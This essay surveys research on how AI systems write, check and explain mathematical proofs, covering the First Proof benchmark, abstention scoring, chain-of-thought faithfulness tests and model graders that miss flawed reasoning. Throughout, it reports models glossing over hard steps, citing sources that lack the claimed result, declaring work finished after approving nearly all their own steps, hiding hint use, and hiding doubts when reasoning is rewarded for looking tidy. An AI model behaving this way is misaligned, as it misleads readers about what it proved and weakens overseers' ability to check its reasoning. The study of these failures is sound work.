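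Referees passed a solution if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, and one passing solution used a new approach that impressed the referees. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best single system got six or seven problems basically right. No system made substantial progress on one problem, which was in metric geometry.

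Referees repeatedly found that the solutions tended to work out routine parts in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest steps. The solutions sometimes justified a key claim only by appeal to "standard arguments" or cited papers that did not contain the claimed result, even though the harnesses included citation checks. Although this summary is qualitative and gives no counts, it supports Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's point better than their own eight proofs do, because it comes from specialists reading the work of much stronger systems.

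These proofs spell out the routine steps and omit the hard ones, the reverse of usual practice. This can mislead a reader who takes thoroughness as a sign of care. In the attempt on Srivastava's inequality, for example, three pages of correct standard facts are very little evidence that the fourth page is correct.

Some systems may be closer to flagging gaps usefully than their final text suggests. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that in tests on 33 problems, mostly open questions from working mathematicians, the harness often got stuck repeatedly trying to patch one specific issue without getting any nearer to a complete solution. A system that keeps returning to the same issue has in effect located a gap, so an honest write-up would only have to say where it is.

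Without such flags, referees have to find the unresolved steps themselves. Abouzaid told Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences that one of the main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions". Researchers are trying to automate the checking, and *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tests model judges on 59 invalid and 35 valid First Proof solutions.

### When a wrong proof costs points

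In the second batch, systems had no reason to withhold a proof, since a rejected proof and a missing one both counted as not passing. Only one of the 40 possible solutions was missing, because of a technical fault.

First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores for its third batch, in October 2026, so that submitting nothing would score better than submitting a wrong proof. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* that referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and that a proof counted as correct at 0.5 or more. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a blank scored zero, as did a partial result that the system acknowledged as partial. If a wrong proof would receive the full penalty of −1, a proof is therefore worth submitting only if it is more likely right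 than wrong.

The team tested five systems, again giving each one 24 hours and no human input. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models they used and marks problems as unsubmitted for only one system, Siege, which Anthropic supplied.

| System | Underlying model | Correct | Submitted but not correct | Not submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 | 1 | 0 |
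| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

An extreme version of the new rule shows its effect most clearly. If a correct proof earned 1 point, any other submission lost 1, and declining a problem scored 0, ProofCouncil would have 8 points, GPT-6 Astra 4, Siege 1, MerLean −2 and Humanize −10. Siege would beat MerLean with one fewer correct proof because it declined five problems. Had it submitted wrong proofs for those five, it would have scored −4. Humanize, the only entrant built on an open-weight model, would have scored higher by declining every problem. The real scores were averaged over referees and were less extreme.

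Researchers call declining to answer *abstention*. It is hard to say whether Siege abstained on the right problems. Other systems solved all five that it declined, so they were within reach of AI, but Siege's own drafts may well have been wrong. Ansatz, a harness that Jiang, Zhang and colleagues built and ran on the same ten problems, failed to solve the fourth and ninth within its time limit, and Siege had declined both. That would happen by chance about two times in nine, so it is weak evidence that Siege abstained on the harder problems.

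It is also unclear whether the penalty caused the abstentions. Deliberate abstentions rose from 0 in 40 chances to 5 in 50, but all five came from one system that had not taken part before. Nobody ran the same systems on the same problems without the penalty.

Abstaining is better for the reader than giving a wrong proof, but it doesn't show which step failed or how much of the argument stands. A proof that is complete except for one lemma, clearly marked as unproved, could save a mathematician weeks, but a system gains nothing by writing it because the scoring gives an acknowledged partial result the same zero as a blank. In their own evaluation of Ansatz on the second batch, Jiang and colleagues instead counted a partial answer to one problem as a pass. They label the answer as partial but include it in their headline total of ten out of ten.

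Correct proofs can be hard to check too. The referees judged the citations adequate in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions and 7 of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for exposition, though 9 of the 10 were correct.

### Declaring the work finished

A system that may abstain has to decide whether it has finished, and an experiment with Ansatz shows that a model can do this badly when it judges its own work. Ansatz normally sends each intermediate result to a separate model for checking. In one variant, Jiang and colleagues let the models that produced the results also check them, using the same instructions. Across the ten second-batch problems, these models rejected 3 of 831 submissions.

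A fresh model then re-read 206 of the approved results and rejected 20. This reduced the number of problems marked as solved from seven of ten to six. The 206 results were not a random sample, and the second model could have wrongly approved or rejected some of them. Even so, a process that rejects fewer than one result in 250 is hardly checking anything. A model can falsely claim to have finished without concealing anything, because if it almost always approves its own steps, it will report success whenever it reaches the end.

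### Strength and candour

Even so, models now solve major open problems. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* resolved long-standing problems or made substantial progress on them. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 more problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of these results are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases. They rate at least three as worthy of a Fields Medal. Of the 372 results, 42% come with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn 3 of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at this level.

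The 372 successful results don't show whether the model admits when it fails. In the other 3,600 or so attempts, it may have written that it had no proof, or it may have confidently presented thousands of failed proofs that OpenAI filtered out. Judging this would require seeing those attempts, but OpenAI released the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten problems, all of them among the successes.

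Strength and candour need separate measurements. Strength is the share of all problems that a system solves. A simple measure of candour is the share of its unsolved problems on which it reports that it has no solution. In the third batch, GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of 10 problems and abstained on none of its 3 failures, while Siege solved 3 of 10 and abstained on 5 of its 7, so the stronger system was less candid by this measure. The measure is crude because it ignores any flags inside submitted proofs, and because a system could score perfectly by declining every problem it would have got wrong along with many it would have got right.

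Assessing how systems present proofs they cannot finish gets harder as the systems improve. ProofCouncil failed on only one problem, which is very little evidence of how it behaves when it fails. First Proof selects problems that already have short human proofs, so the strongest systems may soon fail too rarely to assess. Testing whether they are candid about failure would require problems chosen to be too hard for them. Weaker systems still fail often, and First Proof plans to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to identify how they fail.

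## Whether the written reasoning matches how the answer was reached

First Proof's referees read finished write-ups, but a model usually writes a much longer chain of thought first. That chain of thought seems a good place to look for gaps, because a doubt such as "but 21 = 3 · 7" may appear there even when the model leaves it out of the proof. This depends on the chain of thought being *faithful*, meaning it reflects how the model reached its answer. Researchers have several tests of faithfulness, and the results vary a lot with how much the model needs to write to solve the problem.

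### Gaps in the text and gaps in the computation

A model performs many arithmetic operations to produce each token, and none of them appear in the text. It can therefore do part of a solution without writing it down, and it can also write steps that don't affect the answer.

Suppose a model proving the 4k+3 theorem has worked out internally that N has a suitable prime factor, but writes only "by a standard residue argument". The model should still flag the step as unproved in the text, because the reader can't check reasoning the model didn't write. The model could add that it expects the step to be easy, but that would only tell the reader how confident it is.

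A model may also write a step that did not affect its answer. For example, it may announce a check and multiply 13 by 71, but it would have given the same answer whatever the product was. The derivation may be complete, so the model would have to flag the check as a step that did not affect the answer and that the reader shouldn't count as extra evidence.

A model may also correct an error without noting it. For example, it might write 13 · 71 = 932 and then use the correct value, 923, two lines later. A flag would have to identify the wrong line, give the correct value and list the later lines that use it. Without such a flag, the written steps don't lead to the conclusion, even though the conclusion is correct.

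A complete and correct written proof is valid however the model found it. Faithfulness matters when the written reasoning has a gap or is too long to check, because the reader then has to guess what the model did.

### Hints that the model does not mention

Nobody can read a model's computation in full, so researchers create situations in which they know part of what caused the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic planted hints in multiple-choice questions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models:

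1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Young reports that in Anthropic's test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

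Young used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. They acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's figure. Young's hints were more explicit, and the standard for acknowledging them may have been looser. The standard greatly affects the rate, which for the professor hint was 53.9% under one automatic judge and 97.3% under a procedure that began with a keyword search. These rates are useful for comparing models within one study, but I would not treat any of them as a fixed property of a model.

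Young also searched for keywords in the chains of thought and the final answers separately. About 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. That seems too strong, because a short reply to a multiple-choice question leaves out nearly all of the reasoning. Still, someone who read only the reply would usually not learn about the hint.

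The evaluation organisation METR thinks the usual hints are too easy. A model can use a hint like "the answer is C" without writing anything, so we learn little when it doesn't mention the hint. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) used mathematics problems that the model got wrong in all ten attempts, along with clues that took work to decode. In one, the answer was the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. Among 21,272 runs in which models could not use the clue without writing, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

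METR had to use a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues reliably, and its standard was lenient. In one of its illustrations, a model claims to have seen a calculation in a dream and then carries it out correctly. This passes because the steps are visible. But someone checking the derivation would still not know why the model chose that calculation, because the reason it gives is invented.

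*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gives another reply to the hint tests. It replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots in the cases those tests classify as unfaithful. If the answer changes, the paper counts the original text as faithful by this measure, because the model depended on what it wrote even though it left out the hint.

### Cutting and corrupting the text

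The three-dots test comes from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They collected chains of thought from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks, cut each chain off after each sentence in turn, and made the model answer at that point. If that answer matched the final one, the remaining text had probably not changed it.

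Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into the model's written reasoning, and in one example the model was clearly using that text. In the problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. They changed the 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning. The model continued from there, got 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

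The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On seven of the eight tasks, the 175-billion-parameter model also depended less on its chain of thought than a 13-billion-parameter model did, which suggested that better models would be less faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* later questioned whether the measure captures faithfulness or just accuracy. A model that can answer correctly without written reasoning will probably give the same answer when that reasoning is shortened.

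Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, avoided this problem with a task that models can't do in their heads. The model tracks four letters through a series of swaps and writes the new arrangement after each one:

> Start with A B C D. Swap positions 1 and 2: B A C D. Swap positions 2 and 3: B C A D.

Xin replaced one arrangement in the text with a wrong one. If the second arrangement above becomes B A D C, a model that relies on the text will finish with B D A C, while one that ignores the change will still finish with B C A D.

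The largest Qwen3 model, with 14 billion parameters, followed the altered step 97–100% of the time, depending on the version, compared with 16–18% for the smallest. Without written steps, even capable models did no better than chance on problems with four or more swaps, though the larger models could often answer two-swap problems directly. This fits Lanham and colleagues' results fairly well. Larger models can solve more short problems without writing out the steps, but they rely heavily on the written steps for long ones.

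That is encouraging for faithfulness but less so for finding gaps, because a model that follows its written reasoning will also follow a bad line to a wrong conclusion. The format Xin prescribed didn't allow comments, so the test can't show whether the models would have objected to the altered line if they could.

### Illogical shortcuts and silent corrections

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for similar failures without planting hints or editing text. They gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam, a hard undergraduate mathematics competition, and kept only the responses with the right final answer. One model picked out the steps the stated argument depended on, another answered eight yes/no questions about each step, and the researchers reviewed the suspicious ones by hand. They were looking for clearly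 illogical steps that appeared in the response without acknowledgment that they were illogical.

One problem is to find every n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. The only answer is n = 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried a single pair of values for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n ≥ 2. It showed no such examination. A fairly short proof assumes a solution with no common factor and reaches a contradiction by showing that 3 divides a, b and c when n = 2, and that 2 divides all three when n ≥ 3. In a separate conversation, the same model judged its own step invalid.

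Such shortcuts were about 17 percentage points less common in models trained to think at length. When the researchers generated new responses to problems with a confirmed shortcut, 65% of those responses contained one, against a baseline of 18.8%. Memorised answers don't seem to be the whole explanation, because the pipeline also found shortcuts on a 2024 exam that was newer than the models' training data.

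It is debatable whether this is unfaithful reasoning or just bad proof-writing. The argument for unfaithfulness is that the stated step can't support the answer, so the model presumably reached it another way, perhaps by a good guess. Either way, the written reasoning hides a gap from the reader. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that the usual reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards neither correct intermediate steps nor disclosure of gaps, so they expect shortcuts like this to continue by default.

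They also tested 15 models, plus a pretrained baseline, on 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres to argue that a river in India is not south of a salt flat in Argentina. When asked the reverse, it usually said no again, arguing that "south of" means little across continents. Depending on the model, between 0.04% and 13.49% of pairs showed this systematic inconsistency. Some of it may come from models recalling different facts for the two wordings, but in a median of 18% of the inconsistent pairs, the model changed its argument without changing its facts.

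Silent corrections, which Arcuschin and colleagues call *restoration errors*, are easiest to study by inserting the error deliberately. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that models could still reach the right answer after Lanham and colleagues introduced an error. The models may have repaired the error or ignored it. In Xin's test, where models could not really ignore the text, none returned to the correct sequence in more than 6% of runs. So silent correction is probably most common on easy problems, where a careful reader could repair the line anyway.

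### Steps with no effect on the answer

Lanham and colleagues mostly judged whole chains of thought. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, scored individual steps. They made the model answer immediately after a step and measured the probability p that it gave its original final answer. They did this with the numbers in the step intact or slightly altered, and with the earlier steps intact or altered. The score is

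½ ( |p(step intact) − p(step altered)| with earlier steps intact + |p(step intact) − p(step altered)| with earlier steps altered )

If altering a step lowers p from 0.980 to 0.974 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.310 to 0.306 when they aren't, the step's score is ½(0.006 + 0.004) = 0.005. Zhao and colleagues call steps that score 0.005 or less *decorative*. On a standard set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some of these decorative steps were self-checks. For example, one model simplified a trigonometric expression and then wrote "Check" above a calculation that barely affected its answer.

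However, most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, which a derivation may well need. A reader might need the line that states a value even if the model can recompute it from the surrounding lines. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps barely reduced accuracy. Zhao and colleagues then trained a smaller model on chains shortened this way. Its average solution fell from 732 tokens to 488, a cut of a third (the abstract says 66%), while accuracy stayed at 88%. This training saves computation, but it could also teach a model to leave out lines that a reader needs to verify the result.

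Readers can't easily tell which steps in a model's written reasoning affected its answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had a model finish its solution 50 times from each point and measured how each step changed its chance of reaching the same final answer. In one solution, a remark that there might be an error in the problem setup didn't change that chance, but a similar remark about the coordinates of point A raised it from about 52% to 94% because it led the model to a sign error. Judge models asked to pick out the important steps did poorly. Models trained for the task reached about half the achievable score on solutions with wrong answers, but only 10–20% of it on solutions with right ones. The solutions came from small models, so results may differ for larger ones.

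How closely the written reasoning matches the model's internal state also depends on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared how early they could predict the final answer from a model's internal activations with how early another model could predict it from the text. On general-knowledge questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer could often be predicted from its activations long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the two predictions improved together. The difference between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones, where 0 means they improve at the same rate. For GPT-OSS-120B the drop was smaller, from 0.435 to 0.227. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the model's internal confidence also shifted a lot, so "wait"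 in the text is often a sign of real uncertainty.

A model can reach an answer before it has a proof, though. *Drop the Act* (2026), which trains models to stop writing once the answer has settled, acknowledges that making a model answer early shows only when the right answer becomes available, not whether the visible reasoning implies that answer or caused it. A model may be confident that n = 1 is the only solution and still have the whole proof to find. Text that looks performative to someone measuring only the answer may be where the model works out the derivation.

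### The dispute over reading chains of thought

*Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also present them as a way to interpret the model, and argues against doing so. Several researchers interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* have similar doubts. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University calls the reasoning text "mumblings" that help a model retrieve an answer, much as muttering related words can jog a person's memory. When his group replaced a model's correct reasoning traces with wrong or irrelevant ones, the model performed no worse on a formal reasoning task. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, doubts that reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to report their reasoning faithfully.

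Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view, that the company's model reasons "like a human would". METR's case is more modest and, I think, stronger. It doesn't depend on training that rewards faithfulness. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, the text has to contain the necessary information in some form, and in METR's experiments it was almost always readable.

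The two sides are partly discussing different tasks. Kambhampati's result shows that text can help a model even when its literal meaning does not reflect the model's reasoning. Xin's result shows that the exact content of a line can determine the answer to a long calculation. Finding a hard proof is probably more like a long calculation, so I expect the chain of thought to contain much of the reasoning that produces the proof.

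A model needs a lot of text to find a lemma, but almost none to decide to write "by a standard argument" instead of proving it. The argument from necessity therefore gives good reason to expect a model's attempts at a hard step to appear in its written reasoning, but much less reason to expect a decision to hide a failed attempt to appear there.

### Reading for gaps, and rewarding how reasoning looks

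Most readers never see the full chain of thought. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw text. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn that a summary may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, the parts a reader looking for gaps would most want. They did not measure how often this happens.

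Even with the full reasoning text, a judge can miss errors. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models some code, another model's reasoning and final answer about whether the code had a security flaw, and the reference answer. The jury rejected only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. In one it accepted, the model claimed that a hidden null character would make a program reserve too little memory for a copied string. This can't happen, because the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same character. A stricter rubric made the jury reject almost everything, including correct analyses. By contrast, METR's automatic detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. Detecting that a model used a clue seems to be much easier than detecting a false technical step.

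A doubt in the chain of thought is worth following up, but the absence of doubts is weak evidence that the reasoning has no gaps. Arcuschin and colleagues likewise recommend using chains of thought to discount unreliable answers, not to certify good ones. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, so readers have little help in judging how far to trust a particular model.

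Rewarding chains of thought for looking rigorous can penalise a model for expressing doubt. Suppose a model trained with GRPO gets all 16 answers to a problem right, so correctness alone gives no training signal. A judge then adds 0.1 for tidy reasoning but withholds it from eight chains that contain an unresolved doubt. The rewards are 1.1 and 1.0, with a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the style bonus alone gives the tidy chains an advantage of +1 and the doubtful ones −1. In the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the advantages would be only ±0.05, but they would still favour the tidy chains.

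The model can earn this bonus by resolving its doubts or by no longer writing them down, and a judge that misses most wrong steps will often give the bonus in either case. Xin cites work by Baker and colleagues (2025) showing that optimising chains of thought can make models obscure what they are doing. *Drop the Act* mentions a related risk in its own method, that a badly chosen training target could filter out useful uncertainty. It may be safer to leave the chain of thought unscored and reward the model for reporting its doubts elsewhere, such as in the answer or a separate confession.

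## Whether models notice missing steps

A model can only report a doubt that it has, so rewarding it for reporting doubts does nothing about the gaps it fails to notice. Having a model grade solutions is a poor way to measure how many gaps it misses, because a model that can solve the problem can usually give the right grade by comparing its own answer with the solution's, without reading the reasoning.

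### Right answers with damaged reasoning

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) removed this shortcut. Their VAIR ("valid answer, invalid reasoning") dataset contains 1,001 mathematics problems, from grade-school sums to competition questions, each with a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning.

One problem is about Henry's 60-mile bike trip. He stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far he rode between the stops. A complete solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then subtracts 15 from 40 to get 25. Sun and colleagues damaged solutions in four ways, which would look like this for Henry's trip:

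- **Missing premise:** The question no longer mentions where the second stop was, but the solution still subtracts 15.
- **Shuffled reasoning:** The steps are in random order, so the solution may subtract 15 from 40 before it has found the 40.
- **Missing reasoning:** The solution finds that 40 miles remain after the first stop and concludes that Henry rode 25 miles between the stops.
- **Circular reasoning:** The solution declares that the distance must be 25 because 25 is the only distance that fits the trip.

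Graders marked each solution from 0 to 3, and a mark below 3 counted as catching the damage. As controls, they marked 861 sound solutions and 861 with both wrong reasoning and a wrong answer. They also solved the original problems.

All nine models did well on the controls. They solved at least 94.7% of the problems, gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions, and marked down at least 97.4% of the solutions with wrong answers. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, caught only 25.2% of the solutions that had damaged reasoning but a right answer. GPT-5 caught 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5 did best with 83.4%.

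Gemini 3 Flash wrote the solutions with wrong answers, so the graders might have recognised its style. Sun and colleagues therefore had it write 240 more such solutions in the style of the originals. The five models they retested still marked down between 88.75% and 99.58% of them.

They also tested 195 adults in the United States on grade-school problems from the same source. People solved 80.8% of the problems and caught 74.5% of the damaged solutions, a gap of about 6 percentage points. Most of the models caught fewer, though Gemini 3.1 Pro (78.9%) and Claude Fable 5 caught more. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the models also graded harder problems and did worse on them. People spent less time grading than solving, while models wrote more when grading damaged solutions than when solving.

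All the models did poorly on deleted steps, which are the closest to the gaps in a real derivation, and people scored close to chance. Four models built for judging, three of which score solutions step by step, caught between 18% and 49% of the deletions.

A missing subtraction in a grade-school problem is arguably an acceptable omission. Most readers of Henry's solution will subtract 15 from 40 without noticing that the step is missing. The grading instructions list "logical leaps" as an error, but none of the six sample gradings shows a deleted step, though one shows shuffled steps. So some of the failures may just reflect a different view of what a solution needs to spell out.

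This probably doesn't explain most of them. Sun and colleagues also gave four open-weight models a stricter prompt, which told them to fail any solution with gaps or leaps even if its answer was right. The models still passed many damaged solutions. In a breakdown by kind of damage, Qwen3-235B caught 37.5% of the deleted steps, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B caught 13.7%.

### An invented principle

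In another VAIR problem, Jeff has twice as many toy cars as trucks and 60 vehicles in total, so he has 20 trucks. The damaged solution gets this number from a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and a "Law of Categorical Consistency", neither of which exists. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks. It wrote that the explanation was equivalent to t + 2t = 60, solved that equation, and described the two principles as unnecessary terminology.

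The model was partly right, because the solution describes 20 as the number that, when doubled to represent the cars, completes the set of 60, which is roughly the equation in words. But the student never solves the equation or checks that 20 + 40 = 60. GPT-6 Astra did both steps itself and credited the student with them.

Filling in missing steps is harmless in an arithmetic problem about toy trucks, but a grader who does it so readily might also accept the false 4k+1 proof.

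The trucks case is an exception, because models usually catch circular reasoning. Qwen3-235B caught over 99% of it. The invented principles probably make it easier to spot, since they look stranger than a missing subtraction.

Model graders are also too lenient with more advanced work. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which studies automatic grading of university-level proofs, found that human graders traced the chain from hypothesis to conclusion and heavily penalised broken links and circularity. Model judges were reluctant to give zero to anything mathematically coherent, even if it was irrelevant to the problem. They rewarded invented proofs of impossible theorems and penalised solvers who corrected a false premise. Correcting a false premise is much like flagging a gap, so using these judges to provide reward could train models not to flag gaps.

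### Confirming the answer instead of checking the steps

Sun and colleagues attribute much of the failure to *answer confirmation bias*, in which a model that can produce the right answer finds it in the solution and then judges the reasoning too leniently. They looked for this bias in the graders' written output and internal activations, and in the effects of changing those activations.

For the written evidence, Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled each grader's chain of thought, or a summary of it for closed models. Graders often solved the problem themselves before assessing the solution. Many then missed the flaw, while others noticed something odd and excused it. DeepSeek-R1, for example, noted that the solution to Henry's problem never mentions the 15 miles, concluded that the student must have used the number "internally", and gave full marks. Such excuses largely disappeared when the answer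 was wrong.

DeepSeek-R1 noticed the gap, since it identified the missing step in its own text, but it treated the step as done. Better detection wouldn't fix that, but requiring the model to list every missing step in its report might.

The labels are rough. On a sample of 100, they matched human labels for the grader's way of working 73% of the time, compared with about 51% for random labels in the same proportions. The labelling prompt also defined independent solving as solving the problem and then glossing over the student's steps, which builds part of the conclusion into the label. Haiku labelled GPT-6 Astra's response to the trucks problem as tracing the steps, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory.

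#### Reading the activations

The second kind of evidence comes from a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts one property from a model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Sun and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token of each solution, just before the model began its assessment. They trained the probe on sound solutions the model had passed and damaged ones it had failed. On new cases of this kind, the probe distinguished sound from damaged reasoning with about 89% accuracy in GPT-oss-20B. On damaged solutions the model had wrongly passed, the probe's accuracy fell below 50%.

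They also used probes to estimate, throughout the chain of thought, the probability that the model represented the reasoning as valid. For flawed solutions that the model wrongly accepted, this probability began near 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict. This fits the idea that its own chain of thought leads the model to accept the solution.

The drop below 50% may have another explanation. The model's verdict was correct in every case used to train the probe, so the probe could have learned to predict the verdict instead of the validity of the reasoning. It would then fail on the cases where the model's verdict was wrong. Sun and colleagues partly addressed this by training another probe on data that included such cases. For GPT-oss-20B, that probe still did little better than chance on them.

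This overall result hides large differences between the kinds of damage. Each cell in the table gives the percentage the model judged correctly, followed by the accuracy of a probe trained on all the groups, including the cases that fooled the model.

| Damage | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7 / 97.3 | 88.3 / 95.8 | 100.0 / 98.1 |
| Missing premise | 68.2 / 66.4 | 63.0 / 68.0 | 73.2 / 78.0 |
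| Shuffled reasoning | 22.8 / 84.0 | 17.2 / 84.1 | 50.0 / 92.5 |
| Missing reasoning | 41.1 / 56.9 | 13.7 / 65.5 | 37.5 / 70.0 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the models internally detect shuffled and deleted steps but pass the solutions anyway. The evidence is good for shuffled steps, where the probe did far better than the models' verdicts, but much weaker for deleted steps. The probe also beat the verdicts on deleted steps, but it scored only 57–70%, not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Much of its advantage may come from the models passing nearly everything. The activations seem to contain only a faint trace of a deleted step.

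#### Changing the answer inside the model

Sun and colleagues used *activation patching* to test whether the right answer causes the lenient verdicts. They took damaged solutions that had fooled the model and raised each final answer by one, so that 20 became 21. They ran the model on the altered solution and saved its activations at the answer. Then they ran it on the original solution, replacing the activations at the answer with the saved ones. The text still had the right answer, but the model's activations there came from a wrong one.

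Patching every layer flipped 52.2% of the verdicts in Qwen3-4B, 55.6% in GPT-oss-20B, 80.5% in Qwen3-0.6B and 85.6% in Qwen3-235B. Changing the answer in the text had about the same effect. Patching only the layer where the probe worked best flipped between 14.2% and 47.2% of them.

The right answer therefore contributes to the lenient verdicts, but the model may have missed the gap even without it. In one example, the original solution simplified an algebraic expression using an invented "Axiom of Distributional Necessity". After the patch, GPT-oss-20B rejected the solution because the coefficient of a⁵ was wrong, and the part of its reasoning that Sun and colleagues quote doesn't object to the axiom. A grader that missed the flaw but checked the answer would have changed its verdict in the same way.

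Sun and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from training that rewards right answers without rewarding careful evaluation. This is plausible, since a model trained with a final-answer reward gets a lot of practice at reaching answers and little at judging steps. However, they didn't train any models or compare training methods. They could probe and patch only open-weight models, so what they found inside those models may not apply to closed ones such as Claude Fable 5. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did particularly well on missing premises and shuffled steps. Sun and colleagues suggest that some developers may already have found a way to improve how models evaluate reasoning.

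### Reporting gaps that could be filled

Models can also make the opposite error of declaring a step impossible when they have merely failed to find it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested this with 200 proofs in which each line rewrites the previous one using a given list of equations. They removed a stretch of each proof, on average about 12 lines out of 19, and asked models to supply the missing lines. A model that judged the gap impossible to fill had to return an empty list and state its confidence from 1 to 5.

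Of the 200 gaps, 193 could be filled. In one of the other seven, the line after the gap contains a symbol that none of the equations can introduce, so no sequence of steps could reach that line. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, both now old models, each wrongly labeled more than 150 gaps unfillable. Their median confidence was 4, which Arkoudas and Batzoglou count as a 75% chance of being right. Their outputs often gave time constraints or complexity as the reason, which may justify ending the search but isn't evidence that no proof exists.

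Other models nearly always offered a completion. Grok-3 did so for 194 of the gaps and got about 1% of the 200 problems right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 183 and got 82% right. How often a model declares a gap is therefore a poor indicator of its ability to recognise one.

The response format may account for some of the false claims. A model that had failed to find the missing lines had no separate way to report that in its answer. It could return an empty list, which meant the gap was impossible to fill, or write lines that its own reasoning didn't support. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled one such problem well by returning an empty list with low confidence and writing that it had found no valid path but might have missed a simpler one. A flag would let the model mark the gap directly as unresolved.

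The models that filled the most gaps were not always the best calibrated. Gemini 3 Pro got 62% right with an expected calibration error of 0.27, while Claude Opus 4.5 got only 41% right but had a lower calibration error of 0.13. Arkoudas and Batzoglou think good calibration probably needs its own training signal, though they did not test this.

Models also report faults in proofs that have none. In another of Arkoudas and Batzoglou's tests, models checked 300 formal proofs, 53 of which the researchers had corrupted. DeepSeek-V3 reported an error in all 247 sound proofs, and GPT-5.2 did so in 12% of them. False alarms were the most common error overall, partly because sound proofs outnumbered corrupted ones by nearly five to one. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 96% accurate and never called a corrupted proof correct.

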